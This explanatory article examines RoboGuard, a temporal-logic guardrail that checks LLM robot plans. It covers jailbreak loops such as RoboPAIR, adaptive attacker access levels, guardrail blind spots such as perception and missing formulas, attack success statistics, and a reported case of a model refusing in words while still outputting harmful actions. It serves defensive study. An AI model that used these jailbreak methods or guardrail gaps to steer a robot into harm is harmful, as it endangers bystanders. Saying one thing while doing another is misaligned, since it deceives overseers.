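# How well temporal-logic plan guardrails protect robots against adaptive jailbreak attacks

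## What is a plan guardrail for a robot, and what makes a jailbreak adaptive?

A plan guardrail is software that checks the sequence of actions a robot's planner proposes against a set of safety rules before they reach the motors, and stops or replaces the sequence if it breaks a rule. The need for guardrails grew when engineers began using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write robots' plans. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model does something its developers trained it to refuse, and on a robot the result may be a collision or a blocked exit. Some guardrails state the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that an ordinary program can check a plan against them.

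### From an instruction to a sequence of actions

An LLM planner is a language model that turns an instruction in everyday language into a sequence of robot actions. Engineers give it a short list of functions, the model writes calls to those functions, and conventional control software carries them out. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner of this kind from the University of Pennsylvania, built for robots that work outdoors with an incomplete map. The planner has eight functions, including goto(region), which sends the robot to a named place, and inspect(object), which makes it examine an object to answer a question. Others map an area, ask the user for clarification or report that the task is finished.

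The language model fills in the brackets using the world model, which is the robot's record of its surroundings. In SPINE, the world model is a graph of regions, which are points the robot can drive to, and objects, such as cars or boats. A link between two regions marks a drivable path, and a link between an object and a region means the object is visible from that region. Software writes the graph as text in the language model's prompt and adds to it as the robot's sensors find more.

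The SPINE paper gives an example in which a user tells the robot that they need to cross the river. The robot's world model is a graph containing a starting region and a dock, with a path between them, but no boat. Boats are often near docks, so a reasonable plan is to map the dock and then plan again. Mapping adds a boat to the graph, and the robot reports it to the user, who never mentioned one. The main reason to use an LLM as the planner is that it can supply unstated steps like these, and it can do so just as well for a harmful goal.

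Before SPINE runs a plan, a validator tests whether each call has the right type of argument and whether a path to the destination exists. If a test fails, the validator returns an error message to the model. For exploration, it searches for a traversable route and stops at obstacles. These tests catch invented place names and unreachable goals, but they do not check the plan's purpose, so a clear route to a bystander would pass.

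### Why the model's own refusals are a weak safeguard

Developers train commercial LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and this training has some effect when the LLMs control robots. When Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) asked directly for harmful actions in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, a wheeled robot complied 3 percent of the time and a commercial robot dog 8 percent. But refusal training was developed for text, where harm is easier to recognise. Instructions for making a bomb are objectionable in almost any conversation, whereas the same paper points out that a command to walk forward is harmful only if a person is standing in the way.

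The wording of an instruction is therefore not enough to determine whether it is safe. Leaving a box by a door is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the door is an emergency exit. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, add that individually safe actions can combine into an unsafe outcome, so checking the plan one call at a time may miss the hazard. The scene can also change while the robot works, so a search that starts safely in an empty room may become unsafe once the sensors detect a person.

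An LLM's reply to the user can also differ from the commands it sends to the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that a model may refuse a request in words and still produce the executable sequence of actions. The robot's control software then runs those actions despite the refusal. The survey also cites evidence that two instructions with the same meaning can lead a robot to behave differently, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on wording.

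Better refusal training would help, but Robey and colleagues note that most robot makers access proprietary models through their owners' APIs and may lack the infrastructure to retrain one. A safeguard outside the model doesn't require retraining it.

### What a guardrail adds

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these outside safeguards partly by when they act. Some examine the instruction and the camera image before planning starts, some examine the whole plan once it is finished, and others monitor each low-level action just before the robot performs it. Earlier checks stop trouble sooner, but later checks can use more concrete information about the scene. A plan guardrail belongs to the middle group, so it can check the full sequence of actions before the robot moves. If it finds a violation, it can end the task or return the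 violation to the planner for another attempt. Replanning may save the useful part of the task, but it causes a delay.

Guardrails also differ in how they check a plan. Many use a second trained model as a safety critic, which can cover risks that nobody listed in advance. Temporal-logic guardrails use explicit rules, which are precise and readable, but someone has to write them.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) supplies the language for those rules. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas describe a sequence of steps, and their smallest parts are propositions that are true or false at each step. For a robot, a proposition can simply be an action: goto(region_2) is true at the step where the robot goes to region 2. Three operators do most of the work:

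- "Always", written G. The formula G ¬goto(region_2), where ¬ means "not", requires that the robot never go to region 2, perhaps because the floor there is wet.
- "Eventually", written F. The formula F goto(charger) requires that the robot reach its charger at some point.
- "Until", written U. The formula ¬goto(corridor) U inspect(door) requires that the robot stay out of the corridor until it has inspected the door.

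The formal "until" is slightly stronger than the English word. With steps numbered from 0, p U q holds if q is true at some step i and p is true at every step before i, so q has to happen. A robot that never inspects the door therefore breaks the third rule, even if it stays out of the corridor forever. The other two operators can be defined using U. F q is shorthand for true U q, and G p is shorthand for ¬F ¬p, which means that ¬p never occurs.

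The plan goto(region_1), inspect(chair), goto(region_2) breaks the first rule above at its third step, and no later step can repair the breach. Every breach of a "never" rule likewise occurs at a specific step, within a finite part of the plan, so a program can find it before the robot moves.

The method is attractive against jailbreaks because it checks the calls in the plan, so a persuasive story around the instruction doesn't affect whether the check detects goto(region_2). But the check enforces only the formula it is given. A designer's safety rule such as "do not harm others" mentions no region or action, so it must first be translated into a specification, a formal version that fits the scene. Writing specifications by hand is feasible for a fixed factory cell, but not for a robot that discovers its surroundings as it goes. RoboGuard, the guardrail introduced in *Safety Guardrails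 for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a second language model to write them.

### Attacks with and without knowledge of the guardrail

Unlike a chatbot jailbreak, a robot jailbreak must make the model write a harmful plan that consists of calls the robot can execute. Huang and colleagues report that many older chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or functions that do not exist.

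Researchers have automated the search for jailbreaks that work. In an attacker-LLM loop, one language model proposes an instruction, the robot's model answers, and a judge, usually another language model, scores how close the answer comes to the harmful behaviour. The first model uses the score to revise its proposal, and the cycle repeats until it succeeds or runs out of tries. Wang and colleagues allowed ten rounds in their benchmark. Choi reported in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR, a 2024 loop built by Robey and colleagues, jailbroke all three robot systems in their tests with a success rate of 100 percent. The three systems were a self-driving model with open code, a wheeled robot with partly open code, and a robot dog that attackers could reach only through prompts.

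Such a loop is an adaptive attack on a guardrail only if it runs against the guarded robot, so that each revision takes the guardrail's last response into account. In the RoboGuard paper, Ravichandran and colleagues define a non-adaptive attack as one that the attacker prepares offline, without access to the guarded robot. The attacker may still run the loop for many rounds against the planner alone, and the testers then try the finished instruction on the robot with its guardrail switched on.

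Adaptive attacks differ in how much the attacker can see. The robot guardrail studies describe this with three terms from computer security. With black-box access, the attacker sees the guardrail's inputs and decisions. Grey-box access adds either the world model or the specification that the guardrail enforces, and white-box access includes both. An attacker with black-box access can still adapt, because a series of refusals can help them infer what the guardrail blocks.

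These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Huang and colleagues also include the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. The attacker in the RoboGuard tests had no such access, because RoboGuard ran on GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish. In those tests, "white-box" refers to the internal state that the test exposed. A good score against that attacker is useful, but it does not establish an upper limit on what an attacker with complete knowledge could do.

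How realistic each level is depends on who might attack. The survey by Huang and colleagues associates white-box attacks with malicious insiders and major leaks, and treats black-box attacks as the common case for outsiders, who need a lot of trial and error. It describes the grey-box attacker as the most worrying in practice, because attackers can gain partial knowledge of a system from public documentation or reverse engineering. Security testers still put weight on the white-box case because defenders can't choose who attacks them, and NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

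How strong a defence appears depends on whether the attacks used to test it are adaptive. When a loop refines an instruction against the bare planner, it selects for getting the planner to comply, not for passing a guardrail. If a guardrail then blocks that instruction, the test shows only that it stops attacks that weren't aimed at it. That is useful evidence of protection against prompts copied from the internet, but little evidence of protection against a determined opponent. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attackers then break. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Once the attacks took the defence into account, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most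 of the 12.

Those defences were for chatbots and software agents, and a formal check on a robot's plan works differently enough that the 90 percent figure should not carry over. Still, the figure means that anyone who reports a low attack success rate from prepared attacks alone needs to show that it would hold against adaptive ones. An adaptive test only shows what one attacker achieved in a set number of tries, and a well-funded group could do far more than a general-purpose model limited to fifteen queries.

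### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that end in the harmful behaviour, but studies define success differently. In the 2024 robot dog tests, Robey and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the dog physically carried out the requested action. Taheri and colleagues count an attack as successful if the final plan would bring about the harmful outcome, even if no robot or simulated household reaches that state. A language model labels each plan, and people then verify the labels.

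Wang and colleagues use two measures of what happens in a simulated home. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the simulator's final state matches the harmful goal. This rate is typically lower than the bypass rate, because a plan that passes the guardrail can still fail in execution.

The choice of measure can change the reported success rate considerably. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, Taheri and colleagues recorded an ASR of 98.57 percent on 70 instructions they had generated with RoboPAIR. Wang and colleagues also used RoboPAIR against an unguarded GPT-4o planner, and they recorded a hazard success rate of 49.66 percent. The tasks and simulated robots also differed, so the method of counting explains only part of the gap, and it is unclear how much. The difference between an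 ASR from one study and a hazard success rate from another therefore shouldn't be read as a difference between guardrails. It is safer to compare the guarded and unguarded robot within one study.

Sample size matters when attack success rates (ASRs) are small. In a set of 70 instructions, one successful attack raises the ASR by 1.4 percentage points. These studies also report how many safe tasks the guarded robot completes, because a guardrail that blocked every plan would have an ASR of zero but leave the robot unable to do any tasks.

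## How does RoboGuard decide whether a plan may run, and what does it guarantee?

RoboGuard divides the decision between a language model and an ordinary program. The language model applies the designer's safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes the result as an LTL specification. The program then checks the planner's output against that specification, and only a plan that satisfies it may run. Ravichandran and colleagues first posted the design in March 2025 and published it in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026.

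The division suits the two kinds of work. Conventional programs lack the common sense needed to see that "do not physically harm anyone" should keep a wheeled robot out of a room where somebody is standing. But they can check whether a list of actions includes entering that room, and they can do it the same way every time.

### What the designer sets up in advance

Before the robot starts work, the designer supplies the safety rules and a description of the robot. The rules are short sentences in ordinary language. Ravichandran and colleagues used three in their tests: "respect privacy", "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas". The description lists the functions the robot can perform and the type of argument each one takes. For example, goto takes a region.

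RoboGuard gives the root-of-trust LLM, the guardrail's own language model, this material and an explanation of the world model's structure. In computer security, a "root of trust" is a component that the rest of a system relies on to work correctly.

The rules and the function list do not refer to any particular place, so the same three rules can be used in an office and in a car park. To move the guardrail to another robot, a designer mainly has to replace the function list. The planner only has to produce a sequence of actions or a formula that describes one.

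The tests used SPINE as the planner. Both SPINE and the root-of-trust LLM ran on GPT-4o, with different prompts. The researchers set the root-of-trust LLM's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero, so the same scene should produce much the same specification each time.

### From a safety rule to a formula

While the robot works, the guardrail sends the current world model to the root-of-trust LLM as text. The prompt tells the model to take the rules one at a time and to reason step by step about each before it writes anything formal, a technique known as chain-of-thought reasoning. For each rule i, the model writes a formula φᵢ, and the guardrail joins the formulas with "and" (∧) into one specification:

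φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

A plan must satisfy every formula in the safety specification, so adding a formula can only make the guardrail stricter. If the root-of-trust LLM writes a prohibition that the scene doesn't require, the robot can't carry out some harmless plans. If the LLM omits a necessary prohibition, the remaining formulas block the unsafe action only if they happen to cover it too.

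The formulas use a limited set of propositions, one for each pairing of a robot function with an argument that the world model offers for that function. In the paper's example, a robot with the single function goto and a map of two regions has two propositions, one for going to each region. If the robot could also inspect objects, and its map had three regions and two objects, there would be five propositions, three for going to regions and two for inspecting objects.

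This vocabulary ties the specification to actions the robot can take in places it knows about, so the specification has to change whenever the map does. In one physical trial, the attack prompt was meant to make the robot find a person and drive into them, but the map didn't yet contain anybody. RoboGuard let the robot start exploring because nothing in the scene made that dangerous. As soon as the sensors added a person to the world model, the root-of-trust LLM produced a specification that barred the robot from driving towards them, and the robot didn't hit them.

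Each check uses one call to the root-of-trust LLM and about 3,500 to 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), depending on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues consider the check light enough to repeat throughout a task.

### Running the plan through an automaton

The program that checks the plan treats it as a word, which in computer science means a sequence of letters. Here, each letter is the set of propositions that are true at one step. SPINE's actions happen one at a time, so each letter contains a single proposition. For example, the plan goto(hall), inspect(chair) becomes the word {goto(hall)}, {inspect(chair)}.

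To test the word, the guardrail uses an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It has a start state, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each combination of current state and letter, and a set of accepting states. Spot, an open software library for temporal logic, builds the automaton from φ_safe. The procedure that Ravichandran and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

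1. Translate the planner's output into an LTL formula and then into a word. For a planner that lists function calls, the formula and the word amount to the same thing. The intermediate formula is there for planners that produce formal specifications themselves.
2. Put the automaton in its start state.
3. Take the letters in order, and after each one move to the state that δ gives.
4. If the last state is accepting, return the plan. Otherwise, return φ_safe.

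No language model takes part in these steps.

Suppose the world model contains four regions (hall, lab_1, lab_2 and exit), with a chair in the hall and a person in lab_1. Under the rule against physical harm, the root-of-trust LLM should write the formula G(¬goto(lab_1)), which means the robot must never go to lab_1.

The automaton for this formula needs two states. It starts in "clear", which is accepting, and stays there unless the action goto(lab_1) moves it to "breached", which is not accepting. No later action moves it out of "breached".

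A user who wants somewhere to sit might get the plan goto(hall), inspect(chair), goto(lab_2). The automaton stays in "clear" at all three steps, so the plan runs. The plan goto(hall), goto(lab_1), goto(hall) fails because the automaton moves from "clear" to "breached" at the second step and stays there, even though the third action is harmless. The algorithm can therefore catch a forbidden action anywhere in the plan by checking only the final state.

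Blocking an emergency exit calls for a different kind of formula. The robot may have good reason to drive to the exit, and the danger arises if it stays. The listings in the RoboGuard paper include a formula of this shape:

G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit))

The arrow means "implies". Whenever the robot goes to the exit, that step or a later one must be something other than going to the exit. The current step can't be both, so the formula in effect requires a later action.

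This automaton also needs only two states. It starts in "settled", which is accepting. The action goto(exit) moves it to "pending", which is not accepting, and any other action moves it back to "settled". The plan goto(hall), goto(exit) ends in "pending" and fails. If the planner adds goto(lab_2) to the end, the automaton returns to "settled" and the plan passes. A finite plan therefore satisfies the formula unless its last action is goto(exit), because no later action could then satisfy the "eventually". Any other last action satisfies it for every earlier visit to the exit.

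With both formulas in the specification, the plans come out like this:

| Plan | Never go to lab_1 | Do not end at the exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(hall), inspect(chair), goto(lab_2) | satisfied | satisfied | runs |
| goto(hall), goto(lab_1), goto(hall) | violated | satisfied | stopped |
| goto(hall), goto(exit) | satisfied | violated | stopped |
| goto(hall), goto(exit), goto(lab_2) | satisfied | satisfied | runs |

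An automaton can grow exponentially with the length of its formula, but twenty "never" formulas joined together still need only two states, because every violation leads to the same dead-end state.

The exit formula also shows that translating a rule into LTL can lose part of its meaning. The letters of the word are actions, and LTL represents their order but not how long they take. "Do not let going to the exit be the last thing you do" is a reasonable approximation of "do not block the exit", but it puts no limit on how long the robot may wait there. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be the wrong language where continuous motion is critical to safety, and they designed RoboGuard so that another formal language could replace it.

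### What comes back when a plan fails

If the last state is not accepting, Algorithm 1 rejects the plan and returns the safety specification, which is a formula, in its place. It does not search for a similar, safer plan. Some other part of the robot then has to choose actions that satisfy the formula, and standing still is enough to satisfy any "never" rule. Several descriptions of RoboGuard overstate what it does. Huang and colleagues write in their survey that it repairs unsafe plans and alters them as little as possible. On their project page, Ravichandran and colleagues describe it as producing a plan that follows the user's preferences as far as safety allows.

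RoboGuard takes its language of repair from an older method, which it simplifies. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) considers robots whose instructions cannot all be satisfied together. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle, which is acceptable because staying in lane matters less than avoiding a collision. The designer gives each LTL formula a reward, and the algorithm searches a model of the robot's possible movements for the behaviour with the highest total reward. This takes only one search, whereas testing every combination of n formulas separately could take up to 2ⁿ.

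RoboGuard has only two formulas to reconcile, one for the plan and one for safety. Ravichandran and colleagues kept the older method's automaton but dropped its search. The older method's scoring helps explain this simplification, because a formula earns either its full reward or nothing. If the whole plan is one formula and one of its ten steps is forbidden and unavoidable, completing the other nine earns no more than doing nothing. All safe behaviours then rank equally, and returning φ_safe alone is consistent with that ranking, although it leaves "minimally violating" with little meaning.

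The full search would still do better in some cases. For example, Algorithm 1 rejects the plan that ends with goto(exit). If the formula for the plan allows further steps, the full search could keep every action and add one that moves the robot away, which would satisfy both formulas.

Rejecting an unsafe plan outright can protect against jailbreaks better than repairing it. An attacker's plan may be dangerous in ways that the specification misses, and a repaired version would still carry out everything except the part that the guardrail detected. However, legitimate users lose an otherwise useful plan if even one step is unsafe.

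### What Theorem III.2 guarantees

In Theorem III.2 of the published paper, Ravichandran and colleagues state that the control synthesis module, which runs Algorithm 1, always provides a safe plan, meaning one that satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan the planner proposes. They made the same claim in the first version but called it a remark.

Algorithm 1 returns the planner's plan only if the automaton finishes in an accepting state, which happens only if the plan satisfies φ_safe. A plan that violates φ_safe therefore never reaches the robot. This holds however the plan was produced, so it covers plans from jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Experiments can't provide this assurance because they test only a finite number of attacks.

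The guarantee covers only what φ_safe contains. Suppose the root-of-trust LLM overlooks the person in lab_1 and writes no formula about that room. The plan goto(lab_1) then satisfies the specification, the guardrail passes it, and the robot drives towards the person without contradicting the theorem. Ravichandran and colleagues state in the first version of the paper that the guarantee depends on the specification matching the designer's own understanding of safety in that setting. The proof doesn't establish this match, so safety depends on trusting the root-of-trust LLM instead of the planner. How often that LLM writes a faulty specification has to be measured in experiments.

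"Always" also needs a qualification when the plan fails, because returning φ_safe leads to a safe plan only if some plan satisfies φ_safe. If one formula forbade the robot to visit the dock and another required it to visit the dock eventually, no plan could satisfy both, and the automaton would reject every plan. This errs on the side of safety but leaves the robot with no plan.

The guarantee covers only the plan. Conventional control software must then turn a command such as goto(lab_2) into movement, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it does this. Huang and colleagues describe a complementary tool for that level, the control barrier function, which adjusts the motor commands just enough to keep the robot within a set of safe states. It protects against dangerous movement while the robot carries out an action that the plan guardrail has allowed.

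### Are the formulas really "co-safe"?

The proof relies on a claim by Ravichandran and colleagues that the formulas for the plan and for safety are finite by definition and therefore "co-safe", so a check with a Büchi automaton will give the correct answer. A Büchi automaton has the parts described above, but it is meant for behaviour that never ends. It accepts an infinite word if the word takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. Under the usual definitions, however, neither formula in the worked example is co-safe.

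*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives those definitions for infinite words. A bad prefix is a finite beginning whose every infinite continuation violates the formula. A formula is a safety formula if every infinite word that violates it has a bad prefix. A good prefix is a finite beginning whose every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, and a formula is co-safe if every infinite word that satisfies it has a good prefix.

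"Eventually reach the charger" is co-safe, because once the robot has reached the charger, nothing it does later can undo that. "Never go to lab_1" is a safety formula. It has the form "always p", which Kupferman and Vardi use as an example, and its bad prefixes are the finite words with a step at which p is false. It is not co-safe, because a robot that has stayed out of lab_1 for any number of steps may still enter at the next one, so no finite prefix can guarantee that the formula holds.

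The exit formula belongs to neither class. Over an endless run, it requires actions other than goto(exit) to keep occurring. No finite beginning can permanently violate or satisfy this requirement, because the robot's later actions can always change the outcome.

The theorem still holds because plans are finite. If a plan is written as w₀ w₁ … wₙ₋₁ and the operators range over only those n steps, then G(¬a) holds if no letter contains a, and G(a → F ¬a) holds if every letter that contains a is followed later in the plan by one that does not. A finite automaton can decide both formulas once it has read the last letter. It is therefore enough that plans are finite and that the automaton uses the same finite-plan semantics, so the formulas don't need to be co-safe in the standard sense.

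That second requirement can change whether a plan passes. A finite plan can be made to fit an infinite-word tool by assuming that the robot does nothing forever after the plan ends. In those empty steps, goto(exit) is false, so every finite plan satisfies the exit formula, even one that leaves the robot in the doorway. If the last action is instead assumed to repeat forever, that same plan violates the formula. The verdict on G(¬goto(lab_1)) is the same either way, because neither convention adds a new kind of action. The choice of convention therefore matters for rules about how a plan ends, but not for simple prohibitions.

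Spot's operators are defined over infinite words. According to Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*, a user who wants the finite reading has to rewrite the formula first. The rewrite adds a proposition called "alive", which starts true and at some point becomes false forever, and it applies the original operators only while "alive" is true. An "eventually" requirement therefore can't be satisfied after the plan has finished. Spot's *ltlf2dfa* tool translates finite-trace formulas directly into finite automata, without this rewrite.

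In the appendix to the first version of the RoboGuard paper, Ravichandran and colleagues describe neither route. They convert the formula into a Büchi automaton and accept the plan if the last state is accepting. This matches the finite reading for the two small automata in the worked example, but not for every Büchi automaton. For example, an automaton for the exit formula could enter its accepting state only at every second action other than goto(exit). It would accept the same infinite words as the simpler automaton, because a run with infinitely many such actions also has infinitely many second ones. But it would reject the finite plan goto(exit), goto(lab_2), which contains only one. Since two automata can accept the same infinite words but give different results for a finite plan, the proof needs an argument about how the automaton was built, which "co-safe" doesn't supply.

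How much this matters in practice depends on the formulas that the root-of-trust LLM writes. For plain prohibitions, the check is sound on either account, and a designer could ask for formulas close to that form. Kupferman and Vardi cite a simple syntactic test: a formula is a safety formula if it applies "not" only to single propositions and its only temporal operators are "always" and "next". If a plan breaches such a formula, the guardrail could show the user the part that does so.

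The finite reading also means that a verdict applies only to the plan that was checked. One plan may avoid lab_1 and pass while the next does not, so RoboGuard must check each new plan, which is one reason it runs in the robot's control loop. The exit rule is more delicate, because extending or shortening a plan can change the verdict. If a planner works in stages, RoboGuard may reject a stage that ends at the exit, even though the next stage would have moved the robot on. Conversely, an obstacle or a fault may interrupt an approved plan and leave the robot at the exit, where the full plan would not have left it. The theorem does not cover such interruptions, because it applies to the whole plan as submitted.

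### What an attacker can and cannot reach

The theorem would be of little use against jailbreaks if the attacker could also rewrite φ_safe. RoboGuard's main protection against that is to keep the user's text away from the root-of-trust LLM. An attacker who controls only the instruction can reach:

- the planner's prompt, and through it every function call and every argument in the plan;
- to a limited extent, what the robot sees, because the plan determines where it drives and so which parts of its surroundings enter the world model.

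The same attacker cannot reach:

- the safety rules and the function list, which the designer fixed before the robot started work;
- the root-of-trust LLM's prompt, which combines that material with the world model and leaves out the user's instruction;
- the program that builds the automaton and runs the plan through it.

The plan is the only input to RoboGuard that an attacker can influence, and no language model in the guardrail reads it. A guardrail that asks a second language model to judge the conversation lacks this separation, because the judge also reads the text that misled the planner.

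Shielding restricts what an attacker can change, so even the white-box attacker in the RoboGuard tests could not edit the specification or the world model. It does not stop an attacker from learning what they contain. That knowledge does not help with a plan that φ_safe forbids, but it may help the attacker find a harmful plan that φ_safe permits. Protection against an informed attacker therefore depends on how completely the specification covers harmful plans, which the theorem takes as given.

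The world model is the other weak point. It is the only outside input the root-of-trust LLM receives while the robot is running, and Ravichandran and colleagues list its accuracy as a main limitation of the method. If the sensors miss the person in lab_1, the root-of-trust LLM has no basis for writing a formula about the room, and the automaton enforces a specification that doesn't account for that person. Ordinary noise can cause this, and so can deliberate interference with cameras or laser scanners, though an attacker would need more than control of the instruction to interfere with them.

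Ravichandran and colleagues regard protecting the robot's perception as a separate problem that needs its own safeguards. All five later wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) with four other researchers. In that *Science Robotics* article, they call for layering several context-aware safeguards on the same robot, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

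## How far did unsafe executions fall when the attacker did not know about the guardrail?

RoboGuard stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that attackers had prepared without access to it. In simulations by Ravichandran and colleagues, prompts from RoboPAIR succeeded 92.3 percent of the time against the LLM planner alone and 2.3 percent of the time with the guardrail on. The automaton enforces whatever specification the root-of-trust LLM gives it, so these experiments mainly measure how often that LLM misses a hazard. They covered seven kinds of harm and one type of robot.

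### The harmful behaviours and the maps

Ravichandran and colleagues took the seven harmful behaviours from the earlier RoboPAIR study, replacing two that make little sense outdoors with close equivalents. They wrote ten wordings of each behaviour, which gave them 70 instructions.

The robot in these tests can't lift, throw or detonate anything, so any harmful plan has to consist of driving, mapping and inspecting. The specifications printed in the RoboGuard paper show what kind of formula would stop each behaviour:

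| Harmful behaviour | Outdoor version | Formula that would stop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detonate a bomb near people | same | never go to a region with a person in it |
| Knock a shelf onto someone | knock a road sign onto someone | never go to a region with a person in it |
| Collide with a person | same | never go to a region with a person in it |
| Block an emergency exit | block a road | after going there, do something else |
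| Enter a keep-out zone | same | never go to a hazardous region |
| Search for a weapon | same | never inspect a tool that could injure someone |
| Watch a person covertly | same | never inspect a person |

None of the three safety rules mentions exits or weapons. In one printed indoor example, the root-of-trust LLM derived a formula for each from the rule against physical harm. Its prompt helped with the exit formula by including an example of the same shape.

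The researchers ran each instruction in three kinds of environment: a small indoor space based on a laboratory, a large indoor space based on a whole floor of an office building, and an outdoor space based on the grounds of an office park. The three sites together cover nearly 20,000 square metres. The researchers started from maps built by the robot's own software, then added and removed regions and objects at random. Running seventy instructions in three environments gave 210 evaluations per attack.

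The simulation supplies only the map that a robot would have built, so the resulting rates measure how often a harmful plan got through, which is not quite the same as how often a robot would have hurt somebody. Ravichandran and colleagues' definition of ASR also does not specify who or what judged each plan.

### Three attacks prepared in advance

The weakest of the three non-adaptive attacks gave the planner only the harmful instruction. A second placed the same instruction inside a fixed text that the researchers had written to get past the planner's refusal training.

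The third attack, RoboPAIR, ran for five rounds against the unguarded planner, half as many as Wang and colleagues allowed in their benchmark. GPT-4o served as both attacker and judge. RoboPAIR also uses a syntax checker, a model that scores whether the planner's reply would work with the functions the robot has.

The published results are below. The last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of runs.

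| Attack | ASR without guardrail | ASR with guardrail | Approximate successes in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3, then fewer than 1 |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% | 173, then 2 |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% | 194, then 5 |

GPT-4o refused almost all the direct requests on its own, so the guardrail had little to block. The fixed template got past that refusal training in more than four runs out of five. Five rounds of automated revision raised that rate by only ten percentage points, so an attacker who faces only the planner hardly needs them.

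The guardrail greatly reduced unsafe executions under both of the stronger attacks. Dividing 2.3 by 92.3 suggests that it let through about one in forty of the harmful plans that RoboPAIR produced. RoboPAIR did slightly better than the template against the guarded robot, but only by about three runs, too few to rank the two attacks. All the safe tasks, such as counting chairs or looking for a lost computer, still ran in all of these tests.

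An example in the appendix shows how the guardrail can block an attack without understanding it. The attacker wanted the robot to place a bomb where it would hurt people. The map contained three people, two of them in the same region, and the jailbroken planner chose to drive there. The root-of-trust LLM hadn't seen the instruction and wrote nothing about bombs. It had forbidden the robot to enter either of the regions with people in them because of the risk of a collision, and that was enough to reject the plan. (The appendix text describes this attack as non-adaptive, while the caption calls it an adaptive black-box attack. The check works the same way in both cases.)

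Prepared attacks did so badly partly because their preparation did not reward plans that were harder to catch. A planner that complies with a request to hurt someone tends to drive straight towards a person, which the guardrail can easily detect if the person is on the map.

### How precise is 2.3 percent?

With 210 runs per attack, the 2.3 percent ASR represents about five successes. If the true rate were 5 percent, 210 independent runs would still produce five or fewer successes about one time in twenty. By that standard, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, roughly double the reported figure.

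The 0.2 percent rate for direct requests can't come from a single count of 210 runs, because one success would be 0.5 percent. A rate that rounds to 0.2 percent requires at least 400 runs. The published table gives standard deviations, but Ravichandran and colleagues do not state what they are based on. The rates may be averages over several repetitions of the whole test. That would make the sample larger than 210, although repeating the same instructions adds less information than testing new ones.

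A more serious problem is that ten wordings of one behaviour are not ten independent tests of the guardrail, because the guardrail never receives the wording. For a given map, the root-of-trust LLM should write much the same specification whatever the user has asked for. Suppose all ten wordings of "block the exit" lead to the same plan. All ten plans would pass if the LLM wrote no formula about the exit for that map, and all ten would fail if it did. On any one map, the extra wordings mostly test whether the planner will comply, so they make the 92.3 percent figure more reliable but do much less for the reliability of the 2.3 percent figure.

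Statisticians have a standard adjustment for grouped data like these. If n runs come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the runs carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each behaviour in each kind of environment is treated as one group, there are 21 groups of ten wordings. The effective sample would be 210 if wordings within a group were unrelated (ρ = 0) and 21 if they always succeeded or failed together (ρ = 1). With ρ at 0.5, it would be about 38. An ASR of 2.3 percent would then correspond to about one success in 38 independent runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent.

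The real value of ρ is unknown. Randomising the maps should lower it, because the root-of-trust LLM may overlook a hazard on one map and notice it on the next. But the behaviours also overlap. Three of the seven (90 of the 210 runs) depend on a formula that keeps the robot away from people, and one instruction about knocking an object onto someone appears twice, word for word.

The overall rate also doesn't show whether the failures were concentrated in a few behaviours. If all five successes came from one behaviour, the guardrail would have failed in 5 of that behaviour's 30 runs, or about 17 percent, and in none of the other 180. The failure rate may also depend on the environment. In a separate comparison that used only the office floor, RoboPAIR succeeded against the complete guardrail 4.3 percent of the time, which is consistent with three successes in 70 runs. That is nearly twice the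 overall rate, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Chance could not plausibly explain a drop from 92 percent to 2 percent, even if the test amounted to only 21 independent runs. The remaining rate is less certain and might be 1 percent or 10 percent. It is harder still to predict how the guardrail would handle an eighth kind of harm, because the test covered only seven behaviours. The guardrail's designers also helped create SPINE and RoboPAIR, so tests by other groups would provide stronger evidence.

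### The trials on a real robot

Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot with a depth camera, a laser scanner and a computer that detected objects and added them to the map as the robot drove. The guardrail therefore had to rely on a map that could contain errors from the robot's sensors and software, whereas in simulation the researchers had decided what the map contained.

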